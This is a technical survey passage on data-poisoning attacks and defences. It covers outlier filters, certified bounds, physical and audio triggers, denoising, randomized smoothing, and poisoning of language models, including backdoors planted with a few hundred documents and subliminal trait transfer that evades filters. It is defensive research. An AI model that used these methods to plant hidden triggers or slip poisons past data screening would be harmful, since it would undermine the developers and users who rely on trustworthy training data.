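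The poisons also only have to evade automatic scores. The optimisation does not keep their labels plausible to a human reader, and the influence attack starts from examples with flipped labels, so a reviewer might still recognise them. Placing poisons in tight groups also creates a pattern that another kind of filter could use. None of the five filters looks for compact groups, as spectral signatures does, or for near-duplicates. Such filters remain uncommon for at least image–text data. According to *TraceGuard*, existing filters for that data still judge each pair separately, even though a poisoning attack depends on the combined effect of many pairs.

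### The filter as a bound

Even a filter that catches none of an adaptive attacker's poisons can reduce the damage, because it forces the attacker to choose poisons that the filter accepts. Koh and colleagues consider the L2 filter essential because, without some limit on how far a poison can be from the clean data, an attacker could change the model arbitrarily. The slab filter also helped. With 1% poisoned data, the error on Dogfish reached 8% without it but 5% with it.

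Steinhardt and colleagues used this idea to calculate how much harm any attacker could do after outlier removal. Suppose there are $n$ clean examples $D_c$, and the attacker adds $\alpha n$ poisons $D_p$ from a feasible set $F$ that the poisons cannot change. Let $L$ be the total loss on a dataset, $\hat\theta$ the model that the defender trains, and $\theta$ any other model the defender could have chosen. Then

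$$\frac1n L(\hat\theta;D_c)\;\le\;\frac1n L(\hat\theta;D_c\cup D_p)\;\le\;\frac1n L(\theta;D_c\cup D_p)\;\le\;\frac1n L(\theta;D_c)+\alpha\max_{(x,y)\in F}\ell(\theta;x,y).$$

The first step holds because losses are never negative, so adding the poisons can't lower the total. The second holds because training finds the model with the lowest total loss. The third replaces every poison with the one $\theta$ fits worst among those the filter would let through. The right-hand side, $U(\theta)$, no longer depends on which poisons the attacker chose.

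Every model $\theta$ therefore gives an upper limit, and the defender wants the lowest one. The exact quantity that Steinhardt and colleagues want to limit is the minimax loss

$$M=\max_{D_p\subseteq F}\;\min_\theta\;\frac1n L(\theta;D_c\cup D_p),$$

in which the attacker chooses poisons to make the loss as large as possible, and the defender then chooses the model that makes it as small as possible. It follows that $M\le\min_\theta U(\theta)$.

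To find a good limit, they simulate a game between an attacker and a defender. In each round, the attacker adds the feasible point that the current model fits worst, and the defender then adjusts the model. The lowest $U(\theta)$ found in any round is an upper limit on $M$. The added points also form an attack that the researchers can run, and the loss it causes is a lower limit on $M$. If the loss function is convex, the gap between the two limits closes as the dataset grows.

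The guarantee is approximate because it depends on two further assumptions. The first is that the model's loss on the clean training data is close to its loss on new data, which suitable regularisation can ensure. The second is that the filter keeps the clean examples that matter, since the calculation assumes the defender trains on all of them. Steinhardt and colleagues intend the method for comparing defences at the design stage, because it requires clean data that a defender under attack would not have. The guarantee does not cover neural networks because their losses are not convex.

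#### A one-dimensional example

Suppose each example is a single number. Positive examples are normally distributed with mean 2 and negative examples with mean −2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The filter is given these means and deletes every example more than $r$ from the mean of its labelled class. The attacker adds 3% poisons.

Take the model that predicts the sign of $x$ and has hinge loss $\max(0,1-yx)$. Its average loss on the clean data is about 0.083. The worst positive poison that passes the filter is at $2-r$, where the loss is $r-1$ for any $r$ of at least 1, and the worst negative poison is its mirror image. The upper limit is therefore

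$$U=0.083+0.03\,(r-1).$$

| Threshold $r$ | Worst loss of one poison | Upper limit on the average loss | Clean data deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | Unlimited | Unlimited | 0% |
| 10 | 9 | 0.35 | Practically 0% |
| 4 | 3 | 0.17 | 0.006% |
| 3 | 2 | 0.14 | 0.27% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.11 | 4.6% |
| 1 | 0 | 0.08 | 32% |

The hinge loss is at least 1 for every misclassified example, so the same figures are upper bounds on the error rate. With $r=3$, no attack of this size can push the error above about 14%, which is well above the 2.3% error without an attack.

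Lowering $r$ from 10 to 3 removes more than three quarters of what the poisons could add to the limit and deletes only about one clean example in 370. Lowering it from 2 to 1 removes the rest but deletes another 27% of the clean data, which makes it hard to defend the assumption that the filter deletes nothing important.

False labels can still pass the filter. With $r=3$, it keeps any positively labeled point above −1, and about 16% of genuine negatives lie above −1. An attacker could relabel only those negatives as positive.

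In this example, a bounded clean-label attacker who moves 3% of the existing numbers by up to 0.1 each can change the model's average loss by at most 0.003, whereas unbounded poisons can add up to 0.06 to the limit even after filtering at $r=3$. The unbounded case is harder here because a linear model, unlike a deep network, responds only slightly to any small change in its input.

#### Tight and loose limits

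For MNIST-1-7 and Dogfish, Steinhardt and colleagues' own attack reached their upper limit, and that limit was low. With a filter that knew the true class averages, the loss stayed below 0.1 even after they added 30% poisoned data, and the test error never exceeded 4%. Being unbounded therefore helps an attacker very little on these two datasets against this filter.

For Enron and IMDB, the upper limit was well above anything the attack achieved, so the true worst case could lie anywhere between the two. Part of the gap arises because word features must be whole numbers. The upper limit ignores this requirement, while the attack uses approximate methods to meet it. Even so, 3% poisoned data raised the error on IMDB from 12% to 23%. Koh and colleagues later reached 29% with a stronger attack, but the filters in that test were also fitted to the poisoned data.

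Steinhardt and colleagues attribute the difference to IMDB's word features. There are 89,527 of them for 25,000 reviews, and many have nothing to do with whether a review is positive. These irrelevant words give the attacker more places to put poisons without moving the two classes further apart.

Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) develop this explanation in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* They prove that linear classifiers can resist such attacks without any defence if the classes are well separated, each class varies little, and the set of permitted poisons is small. A filter improves only the last condition, so it may not be enough if a dataset's classes overlap.

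They also measured the damage from 3% poisoned data with no filter. The error rose by less than 4 percentage points on MNIST-1-7, about 9 on Dogfish and more than 30 on Enron. The corresponding rises in Koh and colleagues' filtered experiments were close to zero, 7 and 21. The two sets of experiments are not identical, but the comparison suggests filtering removed roughly a third of the possible damage on Enron and a smaller share on Dogfish.

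#### When the poisons move the bound

When Steinhardt and colleagues repeated the MNIST-1-7 experiment with a filter that estimated the class averages from the poisoned data, 30% poisoned data raised the test error from 1% to 40%. On Dogfish, the error rose from 1% to 22%. The poisons shift one class average far enough to rotate the line between the averages, so the slab filter measures displacement in the wrong direction. Points well outside the original feasible set can then pass the filter.

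This attack needs many poisoned points. MNIST-1-7 remained safe when 5% or less of the data was poisoned. On Enron, with 3% poisoned, Koh and colleagues gained only a few percentage points by accounting for how the filter changes. The mathematics is also less secure in this case, because the argument that closes the gap between the upper and lower bounds no longer holds.

### Unbounded poisons in recent work

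Studies from 2025 and 2026 extend the question to language models. In most of them, the attacker writes whole training examples, with no original text to stay close to, so the poisoning is unbounded.

The evidence supports the restricted claim when attackers make no effort to hide. *Winter Soldier* (2025) planted hidden behaviour in language models during pretraining, without requiring the poisons to look natural. An off-the-shelf text-quality classifier rated every poison as low quality, so a developer who dropped low-quality text would have removed them all.

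Poisons that read like ordinary text are much harder to catch. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) mixed 100 poisons into 5,040 benign mathematics examples and tried three anomaly detectors and a language model that judged quality. Most configurations found none of the poisons, and the best missed more than half. In *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025), poisons that teach a model to refuse made up 1% of 10,000 examples. Deleting the half of the data with the highest loss removed 48% of them, about as many as deleting half at random would. The paper's suggested explanation is that the model had already learned to refuse during safety training, so the poisons did not have unusually high loss.

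A filter can also fail by deleting from the wrong end of the ranking. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) tested a filter that removes the examples with the highest loss under a model trained on the poisoned data. Its AUROC was 0.000 for two of the three tasks and 0.029 for the third. An AUROC of 0 means that every poison had lower loss than every clean example, so deleting the lowest-loss examples instead would have caught every poison in those two tasks. Loss was highly effective at separating poisons from clean examples, but the filter relies on poisons having the higher loss. A defender can't know in advance which end to delete from, and an attacker who knows which end the defender chose can design poisons that fall at the other.

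The strongest counterexample to premise 2 is *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026). It builds on subliminal learning, in which a model acquires another model's traits by training on its output, even when the output appears unrelated to those traits. The paper reports that its poison survived eleven defences that work on the data, including one that had another model paraphrase every example, and that even a defender who knows exactly how the attacker placed the poison can't filter it out. It recommends adding checks of the trained model.

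Even a very accurate filter may only increase the number of poisons that an attacker needs. *AI Integrity* (2026) considers a filter that catches 99.9% of poisoned tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), so the attacker has to supply a thousand times as many. In the example, the attacker then needs 287 million tokens, which is still only 0.00029% of the training data. The calculation assumes that the larger quantity doesn't make the attack easier to recognise, which may be wrong if the poisons resemble one another.

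A speech experiment shows the same problem on a smaller scale. The filter in *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense against Poisoning Attacks* (2026) removed over 98% of the poisons in most tests and never more than 8% of the clean recordings. But in one set-up, removing 99% of the poisons still left 54, and a few dozen were enough to raise the attack's success rate sharply.

Theory also gives a reason not to expect filtering to be easier than learning a robust classifier. *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025) proves that removing enough backdoored examples to make the training data safe is nearly equivalent, statistically, to learning a classifier that resists every backdoor of a given kind. A solution to either task yields a solution to the other from a similar amount of data.

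False labels may still help the defender at a later stage. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that if a backdoor enters a model only through the labels of poisoned examples, a defender with access to the model's weights can reconstruct the rule that identifies its triggers. The theorem does not establish this weakness for clean-label backdoors. To use the method, the defender needs as many labelled examples of triggers as the attacker used, and cannot get them from a filter that misses the poisons.

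## Physical objects, speech and text, where pixel bounds do not fit

A pixel norm measures how far an altered image is from its original. When the alteration is faint noise, this is a fair guide to what a person would notice. It is a poor guide when the scene itself changes. Suppose a man puts on sunglasses that cover a tenth of a 224×224 photograph and darken every colour value there by 0.5 on the 0-to-1 scale. If nothing else changes, the ℓ2 norm is

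$$\sqrt{0.1\times 3\times 224^2}\times 0.5\approx 61,$$

about five times the most that a bound of 8/255 allows at this resolution. The ℓ∞ norm is sixteen times the bound. But the photograph looks ordinary, and the man's name is still the correct label, so it belongs with the clean labels and large changes in the four-cell table. In practice he would also have moved between the two photographs, and there would be no original to measure from.

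### Sunglasses as a trigger

In *Towards Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in the Physical World*, Dao, Le and colleagues (2024) tested everyday objects as backdoor triggers. They took 21,238 photographs of ten volunteers, with and without accessories such as sunglasses, hats and fake beards. The attacker wants a face recognition model to mistake one volunteer for another whenever the first wears a particular accessory. Because the accessory itself is the trigger, nobody has to edit an image once the model is in use.

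The study compared two kinds of poison, both correctly labelled. The unbounded kind was a photograph of the person to be impersonated, wearing sunglasses. The bounded kind was a photograph of that person without sunglasses, to which the attacker had added computed noise of at most 8/255 or 16/255.

Poisoning with plain sunglasses photographs mostly failed. When they made up 10% of the impersonated person's images, the attack succeeded 81.5% of the time for one pair of volunteers and never for the other four pairs. In the pair where it worked, the impersonated person already wore eyeglasses in most of the training photographs. Even with no poisons, the model misidentified the other volunteer in 26% of his sunglasses photographs. Adding twelve poisons raised this to 75% in one test, but the average in another test at the same poisoning rate was only 35%. It is hard to separate the backdoor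 from the natural feature here, a difficulty that Khaddaj and colleagues described in general terms.

Dao and colleagues could remove this backdoor by deleting the 34 training images whose features were closest to those of the attacker in sunglasses. The attack's success rate fell from 62% to 6%, whereas it was 70% after deleting 34 of the person's images at random. However, this filter needs photographs of the attacker wearing the sunglasses, which a defender would not normally have.

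The noise-based poisons worked much better. With gradient matching at 16/255 and 10% of the impersonated person's images poisoned, the attack succeeded at least 97.8% of the time for all five pairs. At 8/255, the success rate ranged from 0% to 98%. The attack was weaker on animal photographs, where, at the larger bound, a tennis ball made the model misclassify cats 10% to 36% of the time.

Dao and colleagues tried four filters on one pair for which the attack succeeded 99.7% of the time without a defense. All four filters examine a network's activations. Activation clustering, for example, splits each class into groups and removes a suspicious group.

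| Filter | Poisons removed | Clean images removed | Attack success afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | 62% | 16% | 99.7% |
| SPECTRE | 73% | 20% | 99.7% |
| SCAN | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
| Spectral signatures | 97% | 20% | 0% |

The percentages are consistent with a total of 37 poisons, in which case SPECTRE left ten in the data and spectral signatures left one. Dao and colleagues think the attack depends on a small group of especially effective poisons, which would explain why it made no difference when SPECTRE removed nearly three quarters of them. The success of spectral signatures still contradicts premise 3 for this attack, but the method also removed a fifth of the clean images, and one pair of volunteers is weak evidence.

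The ℓ∞ bound was a poor measure of visibility even for the noise. Dao and colleagues replaced it with a penalty that favours smooth changes that follow the content of the picture. For one pair, this raised the attack's success rate from 52% to 98% and cut the average squared change to the pixels by about four fifths. The image also looked cleaner, so the tradeoff between strength and visibility depends partly on how one measures the change.

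A physical trigger can also expose the attack later. When a fake beard was the trigger for a backdoor, similar-looking objects on the attacker's face also activated it 51% of the time, and other people wearing the beard activated it 12.5% of the time. Users could stumble on such errors, which is much less likely with a computed pixel pattern.

### Spoken commands and a car horn

Engineers measure noise added to speech by its strength relative to the speech, in decibels. Noise 20 dB below the speech has a tenth of its amplitude, and noise 30 dB below has about a thirtieth. This ratio doesn't determine whether a listener will notice the noise, since noise that is inaudible under a loud word may be obvious in a pause.

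*Clean Label Attacks Against SLU Systems* (Li Xinyuan, Joshi and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack on a system that turns short spoken commands into instructions such as "activate the kitchen lights". The dataset had 30,043 recordings. The attacker wanted the model to classify "activate" as "deactivate" whenever a short car horn sounded. To make the poisons, the attacker added computed noise and the horn to genuine, correctly labelled "deactivate" recordings. The noise was faint, but the horn was only 20 dB below the speech, so a reviewer would probably hear a correctly labelled command spoken near traffic. These poisons are clean-label, but only the computed noise resembles the small, hidden changes that make bounded poisons hard to filter out.

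Here too, keeping the labels correct made the attack weaker at a low poisoning rate. With 5% of the eligible recordings poisoned, the attack succeeded 21% of the time, compared with 95% for a version with false labels. With 10% poisoned, the two success rates were almost equal. Li Xinyuan and colleagues then improved the clean-label attack by choosing the recordings more carefully, and tested two defences against it, a filter that deletes recordings containing adversarial noise and a denoiser meant to remove the noise but keep the recording. Both were trained on other speech datasets. The table gives attack success rates in per cent, including the rate after an ideal filter that removes every poisoned recording.

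| Recordings poisoned | No defence | Filter | Ideal filter | Denoiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 79.5 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 4.7 |
| 10% | 99.8 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 82.1 |
| 20% | 99.7 | 23.7 | 5.0 | 87.3 |
| 50% | 100.0 | 17.0 | 4.5 | 58.5 |

A model trained on clean data made the same mistake 1.3% of the time, so at the two lower poisoning rates the filter stopped the attack completely. The filter also did better than the denoiser at every rate. Li Xinyuan and colleagues suggest this is because the filter deletes the whole recording, while the denoiser leaves the horn in place for the model to learn.

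This is a clear counterexample to the claim that clean-label poisons get past filters in general. It is less clear how well the filter would work elsewhere. Its AUROC was between 0.66 and 0.78, so it must have missed many poisons or deleted many good recordings. Results also varied between training runs. With the denoiser at 10% poisoning, the average over ten runs was 46.9%, far from the 82.1% in the table. The attacker knew nothing about either defence. A filter trained to recognise adversarial noise also has the same weakness as image filters that look for traces of one kind of attack.

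### What could replace the bound in text

The number of words changed, the obvious substitute for a pixel norm in text, is a poor measure of how much the meaning changes. Changing "take two tablets" to "take ten tablets" alters one word and could kill somebody, while a paraphrase may alter every word and keep the meaning. When an attacker writes a document from scratch, there is again no original to compare it with.

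The definition of a correct label also has to change for text. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict each next token, so the text is both input and label. In fine-tuning on prompts and responses, the response is the label, and an example can be called clean-label if a competent person would accept the response as a correct answer to the prompt. Three conditions could then replace the pixel bound: the text is fluent, a reader finds it plausible, and its answer is correct. A developer could run a filter for each condition.

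Fluency is the easiest to measure. A defender can compute a text's perplexity under an existing language model,

$$\mathrm{PPL}=\exp\!\Big(-\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(w_t\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})\Big),$$

where $w_1,\dots,w_T$ are its tokens. A perplexity of 20 means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it had to choose among 20 equally likely tokens. Random tokens score very high.

#### 250 documents of gibberish

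*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), the best-known recent study of language-model poisoning, used poisons that fail this condition. Researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and partner universities trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Half of the models were trained on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a standard ratio for using computing power efficiently. The rest, all from the two smallest sizes, were trained on half or twice that ratio. The researchers added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data, which taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

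The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 on every size of model, even though the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's. The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, where the backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed the effect of a given number of poisoned ones.

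None of these poisons were clean-label, because the pretraining poisons contained visible gibberish and the fine-tuning poisons paired harmful requests with answers that a reviewer should reject. Souly and colleagues did not test filters on the data, but a perplexity filter would have a good chance of finding long runs of random tokens. It would not have to find every poisoned document, since removing 150 of the 250 would leave 100, which was too few for the attack to work in these experiments.

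Because the number of poisons is nearly constant, a larger dataset means more flagged documents for people to review without adding to the attacker's work. If documents average 1,000 tokens and the filter catches every poison but also flags 1% of clean documents, reviewers would receive about 120,000 documents for the smallest model, and one in 480 would be a poison. For the largest model, they would receive 2.6 million, and about one in 10,000 would be a poison.

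#### Poisons that read well

An attacker who wants to pass a fluency filter can write fluent poisons. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* used GPT-2, an older language model, to score the fluency of clean and poisoned inputs for three tasks. The poisons scored as more fluent than the clean text in all three.

| Dataset | Median perplexity, clean | Median perplexity, poisoned | Poisons caught |
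|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 24.7 | 20.7 | 2.8% |
| TweetEval Sentiment | 233.1 | 59.0 | 0% |
| FalseReject | 92.4 | 34.8 | 0% |

The filter was allowed to flag up to 5% of clean inputs, so it did worse than flagging at random. Ordinary tweets presumably scored so high because they are full of slang and fragments. These figures are evidence about fluency filters, not clean labels, because they concern the wording of the inputs rather than the correctness of the outputs.

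Plausibility is harder to compute than a pixel bound. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, a detector that learns what normal text looks like had the best F1 score, 0.378, ahead of a language model that judged quality. F1 combines the share of poisons found with the share of flags that are right. Since the detector flagged about as many examples as there were poisons, both shares were probably close to 38%, compared with the 2% expected from chance. A mathematical answer can pass a quality judge and still be wrong, so this test doesn't show whether clean labels helped the poisons.

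*Thought-Transfer* (Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that keeps the answers correct. It targets datasets for reasoning models, in which each example has a question, a long worked solution and a final answer, and it alters only the worked solutions. The altered examples made the trained model behave as the attacker wanted on a subject that was absent from the training data. For instance, poisoned chemistry solutions could produce biased recommendations about online privacy. The attack succeeded more than 70% of the time. Training on the poisoned data also improved scores on three standard reasoning benchmarks by 10–15%, so a developer who judged the dataset by those scores would have a reason to keep it.

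A filter that checks final answers would pass all these examples. Chaudhari and colleagues report that perplexity did not help detect the poisons, and that language models asked to rate the reasoning caught them only by also discarding a lot of good data. They call the attack clean-label, which fits if the label is the final answer. But the model also learns to reproduce the reasoning, so a strict reviewer would have to judge thousands of tokens per example before agreeing that the label is clean. Their formal statement of the attack also puts no limit on how much the reasoning may change, so the attack is not bounded.

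### Traits that pass through filtered data

The text may contain nothing for a reviewer to object to. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) re-examines the 2025 experiment by Cloud and colleagues that introduced subliminal learning. In that experiment, a "teacher" model is told to love an animal, such as cats, and then continues lists of random three-digit numbers. A filter deletes every response that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers. A second model, the "student", trains on the remaining responses. When asked about its favourite animal, the student sometimes gives the teacher's answer.

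Any list of three-digit numbers is a correct response to the prompt, so the data are clean-label. They are not bounded, because nobody makes them by altering an original list. A filter that checks for correctness would remove none of them. There are more than $10^{29}$ acceptable lists of ten numbers, and the trait depends on which of them the teacher tends to produce.

But the effect is fragile. Nief and colleagues trained their students with LoRA, a method that freezes the original network and trains a small set of added weights. A setting called the rank determines how many weights are added. One student gave wolves as its answer 8.9% of the time before training and up to 50.4% of the time afterwards. When the researchers removed the standing instruction that accompanied the training examples, the rate at the same rank fell to 12.9%. The effect also weakened when the rank was very low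 or very high, and disappeared when they trained all the network's weights. Cloud and colleagues had found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, whose fine-tuning method is not public.

Draganov and colleagues tested whether a similar effect persists in ordinary instruction data and between unrelated models. Their poisons were short responses to general prompts, written by a model with a hidden bias toward a target such as the United Kingdom or Catholicism. Filters removed every explicit reference to the target. Most of what remained was unremarkable, such as an answer naming who wrote *Jane Eyre*. These examples are clean-label in the sense that their answers are correct, and they looked harmless to the researchers, who did not run a formal test with human reviewers. They are also unbounded, since the model wrote each response from scratch.

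The filters in this study caught every poison in a conventional backdoor dataset with an odd trigger word, but they flagged between 0.1% and 5.8% of the new poisons, depending on the filter and the target. The basic versions flagged 3.6% and 7.8% of clean data, so they were no better than chance. One of the strongest filters was a language model given a full description of the attack. GPT-4.1 trained on the pro-Catholic data screened by this filter named Catholicism in answer to 66% of questions about its favourites, compared with 64% when a random tenth of the data was removed instead. The filter did find a few traces, such as a message of sympathy in the pro-British data that began "Oh, love, how dreadful".

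Filtering was unusually hard in the main experiments because every example was poisoned. A filter that caught half would have left a smaller dataset that was still entirely poison. In mixed datasets, the effect depended on the poisons' share. Adding 3,000 clean examples to 2,000 poisons gave about the same result as adding 6,000 to 4,000. Extra clean data would therefore dilute a general preference like this one, though it did little against the backdoors that Souly and colleagues studied, which needed a near-constant number of poisons.

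Draganov and colleagues also trained a classifier on samples of clean data and of the poisons for all four targets. It correctly identified which of the five sources an example came from about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Filtering with it stopped only one of four attacks. But in a test of 1,000 examples, guessing would give about 200 correct answers with a standard deviation of 13, so 300 would be very unlikely by chance. A defender with samples of the right poison might therefore learn that a dataset was poisoned without being able to tell which examples to delete.

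## Defences that alter the data or the training instead of filtering

A developer can defend against poisons without identifying them by altering every example in the same way, for instance by blurring all the images slightly before training. Bounded clean-label poisons depend on small, precisely computed changes to the pixels, and a process that disturbs all fine detail will disturb those changes too. If the attacker's bound is tighter, the developer has to sacrifice less detail to disrupt the poison.

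This doesn't work for most unbounded poisons. A photograph of a dog labelled "cat" is still mislabelled after blurring, and a visible trigger may well survive, much as the car horn survived denoising in Li Xinyuan and colleagues' recordings. The perturbation bound therefore makes a poison harder to filter out but easier to disrupt by altering the data.

### Adding noise and removing it again

Hong and colleagues clean the training images with a diffusion model, a network trained to recover images from noisy copies. They adapted the idea from *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2023), which denoises images at test time. The developer takes four steps to defend against poisoning.

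1. Choose a noise level $\sigma$.
2. Add independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every colour value of every training image.
3. Run the diffusion model once on each noisy image to estimate what the image looked like without noise.
4. Train on these estimates in the usual way, with the labels unchanged.

The noise alone would not destroy the perturbation. Suppose an observer knows an image $x$ and the attacker's change $\delta$, and has to tell whether a noisy picture came from $x$ or from $x+\delta$. The total variation distance between the two possibilities is

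$$2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{2\sigma}\right)-1,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For a change of 8/255 to every colour value, $\|\delta\|_2$ is 1.74. With $\sigma=0.25$ on the same scale, the distance is 0.9995, so the observer would almost never be wrong. Even with $\sigma=1$ it is still 0.62.

The third step removes the perturbation because the diffusion model has learned to reconstruct natural images, not $\delta$. It reconstructs the dog and removes the attacker's pattern along with the noise. An attacker might therefore be able to design a pattern that the model reconstructs as part of the picture.

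### How well denoising works

The table gives Hong and colleagues' 2024 white-box results on CIFAR-10. Each cell shows the attack success rate, then the model's accuracy in brackets, both in per cent. Sleeper Agent is a clean-label backdoor for models trained from scratch.

| Attack | No defence | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bullseye Polytope, ℓ∞ | 100 (93.5) | 0 (93.3) | 0 (92.7) | 1 (90.8) |
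| Witches' Brew, ℓ∞ | 65 (92.3) | 9 (86.5) | 3 (71.9) | 9 (46.0) |
| Sleeper Agent, ℓ∞ | 35 (92.4) | 17 (86.1) | 8 (73.0) | 9.5 (47.0) |
| Witches' Brew, ℓ2 | 71 (92.2) | 54 (86.4) | 10 (72.3) | 11 (46.7) |
| Sleeper Agent, ℓ2 | 40.5 (92.4) | 66.5 (84.4) | 19.5 (71.8) | 13 (46.8) |

For fine-tuned models, denoising is a nearly ideal defence against the ℓ∞ attacks, which could change each colour value by up to 16/255. It stopped Bullseye Polytope completely and lowered accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. The pretrained network had already learned to recognise fine detail, so losing some of that detail from the new training images mattered little.

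Models trained from scratch have to learn everything from the denoised images, and they lost much more accuracy. At σ = 0.1, Witches' Brew still succeeded 9% of the time. Ordinary errors would account for only about 1.5% at this accuracy, so the attack probably still had some effect. At σ = 0.25 the success rate fell to 3%, about what ordinary errors would produce, but accuracy had dropped by 20 percentage points.

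The ℓ2 attacks were harder to stop. At σ = 0.1, Sleeper Agent succeeded more often than it did without a defence. An ℓ2 bound lets the attacker concentrate the change in a few pixels, which may help it survive weak noise. Hong and colleagues' 2025 revision still claims in its abstract that denoising reduces attack success to 0–16% in both norms. In the 2024 results above, only σ = 0.5 achieves this for every attack, and at that setting the models trained from scratch were wrong more than half the time.

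Hong and colleagues consider a backdoor ineffective if it succeeds less than 19% of the time, because backdoors typically succeed about 90% of the time. By that standard, the black-box version of Sleeper Agent was ineffective even before they defended against it, since it succeeded only 18.5% of the time under the ℓ∞ bound.

On Tiny ImageNet, where the fine-tuned models had about 59% accuracy, denoising at σ = 0.1 cut the success rate of feature collision from 79% to 3% and of convex polytope from 95% to 14.6%. But Bullseye Polytope still succeeded every time, and Hong and colleagues needed σ = 0.25 to cut its success rate to 10–15%. A defender who doesn't know the attack can't tell in advance how much noise is enough.

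When training started from a network pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a large public image collection, some of the lost accuracy returned. Accuracy at σ = 0.25 rose from 71.9% to 79.0%, and Witches' Brew never succeeded. Even without denoising, the pretrained start cut the attack's success rate from 65% to 14%.

None of the seven attacks in these experiments was designed to survive a denoiser, so the results may not hold against attackers who plan for one. *How Robust Are Randomized Smoothing Based Defenses to Data Poisoning?* describes imperceptible clean-label poisons that remain effective even when the victim trains with added Gaussian noise. These poisons reduce the size of the test-time changes that the model can provably withstand for a whole class, rather than making it misclassify a chosen image.

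### Where the certificate comes from

Hong and colleagues also prove a guarantee using randomised smoothing. *Generalizing randomized smoothing for pointwise-certified defenses to data poisoning attacks* (Rosenfeld, 2020) explains the central step, which is to treat all of training as a single function. This function takes the training set and one test image and returns a predicted class. The defender adds random noise to the training set, trains a model, records its prediction for the test image, and repeats this many times. The final prediction is the most frequent class.

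Let $p$ be the probability that one such run predicts class $A$, and suppose $p$ is above one half. The attacker changes the training set by a total ℓ2 distance $r$, measured by treating the colour values of all the images as one long vector. We want to know how far this change can lower $p$.

Along the direction of the attacker's change, the noise is a single normal variable with standard deviation $\sigma$. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the worst case is a training procedure whose result depends on this variable alone, predicting $A$ whenever it lies below some cut-off $c$. Before the attack,

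$$p=\Phi\!\left(\frac{c}{\sigma}\right), \qquad\text{so}\qquad c=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

The attack moves the variable's mean from 0 to $r$. The probability of $A$ becomes

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{c-r}{\sigma}\right)=\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{r}{\sigma}\right),$$

which stays above one half as long as

$$r<\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

If 99% of runs predict "dog" at σ = 0.25, the certified radius is $0.25\times2.33\approx0.58$. The argument still holds with denoising, because the diffusion model receives only the noisy data and can count as part of the training procedure.

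Under the guarantee, poisoning within the radius cannot change the prediction. The prediction may still be wrong, but Rosenfeld points out that it would have been wrong without the attack too. He recommends this kind of guarantee for decisions such as loans and parole, where nobody should be able to force a particular outcome. Steinhardt and colleagues' guarantee for outlier removal instead limits the average loss, so it can't rule out an attack on one person.

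The defender can only estimate $p$ by training models, which Rosenfeld considered "wildly intractable" when every sample means training from scratch. For label-flipping attacks, he describes a shortcut in which the defender fixes a feature extractor and fits a linear classifier by least squares. The prediction is then a weighted sum of the training labels. The weights don't depend on the labels, so the defender computes them once and needs only one new sum for each set of noisy labels. On MNIST's ones and sevens, this method guaranteed 75% accuracy with 4% of the labels flipped, while an undefended network did worse than guessing. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* gives the full method.

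There is no such shortcut for altered images, because changing the pixels affects the prediction in a much more complicated way. Hong and colleagues instead trained 10,000 CIFAR-10 models. This took 1.7 days on one graphics processor, using a fast training program that needed 15 seconds per model. The models' accuracy ranged from 92% with little noise to 58% with a lot.

### The gap between the certificate and the experiments

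The certified radius limits the total change to the dataset, and it is tiny compared with the attacks in the experiments. Suppose all 10,000 models used the same noise level and all predicted the same class. At 99.9% confidence, the defender could then conclude that $p$ is at least

$$0.001^{1/10{,}000}\approx0.9993,$$

which gives $\Phi^{-1}(p)\approx3.2$. At σ = 0.25, the largest radius that the defender could certify would be 0.80. Changing a single image by 8/255 throughout can use up 1.74.

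An attack that changes every pixel value in 500 images by the full 16/255 has a total ℓ2 size of $\sqrt{500}\times3.48\approx78$, nearly a hundred times the certified radius. To certify against it with the same number of models, the defender would need noise with σ of about 24, which would make any image unrecognisable because pixel values only range from 0 to 1.

Hong and colleagues acknowledge a gap between their guarantee and current attacks, which fail even at perturbation sizes where the guarantee certifies nothing. They suggest that attackers may not be making full use of their bound, or that a better proof might give a larger certified radius. Both explanations seem plausible. The proof has to allow for a training procedure that responds only to noise in the attacker's direction, which no real network does. But when diffusion models denoise test images instead, Hong and colleagues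 report that real attacks come within a few percentage points of the certified worst case. Attackers have studied that problem for longer, so weak attacks may explain part of the gap.

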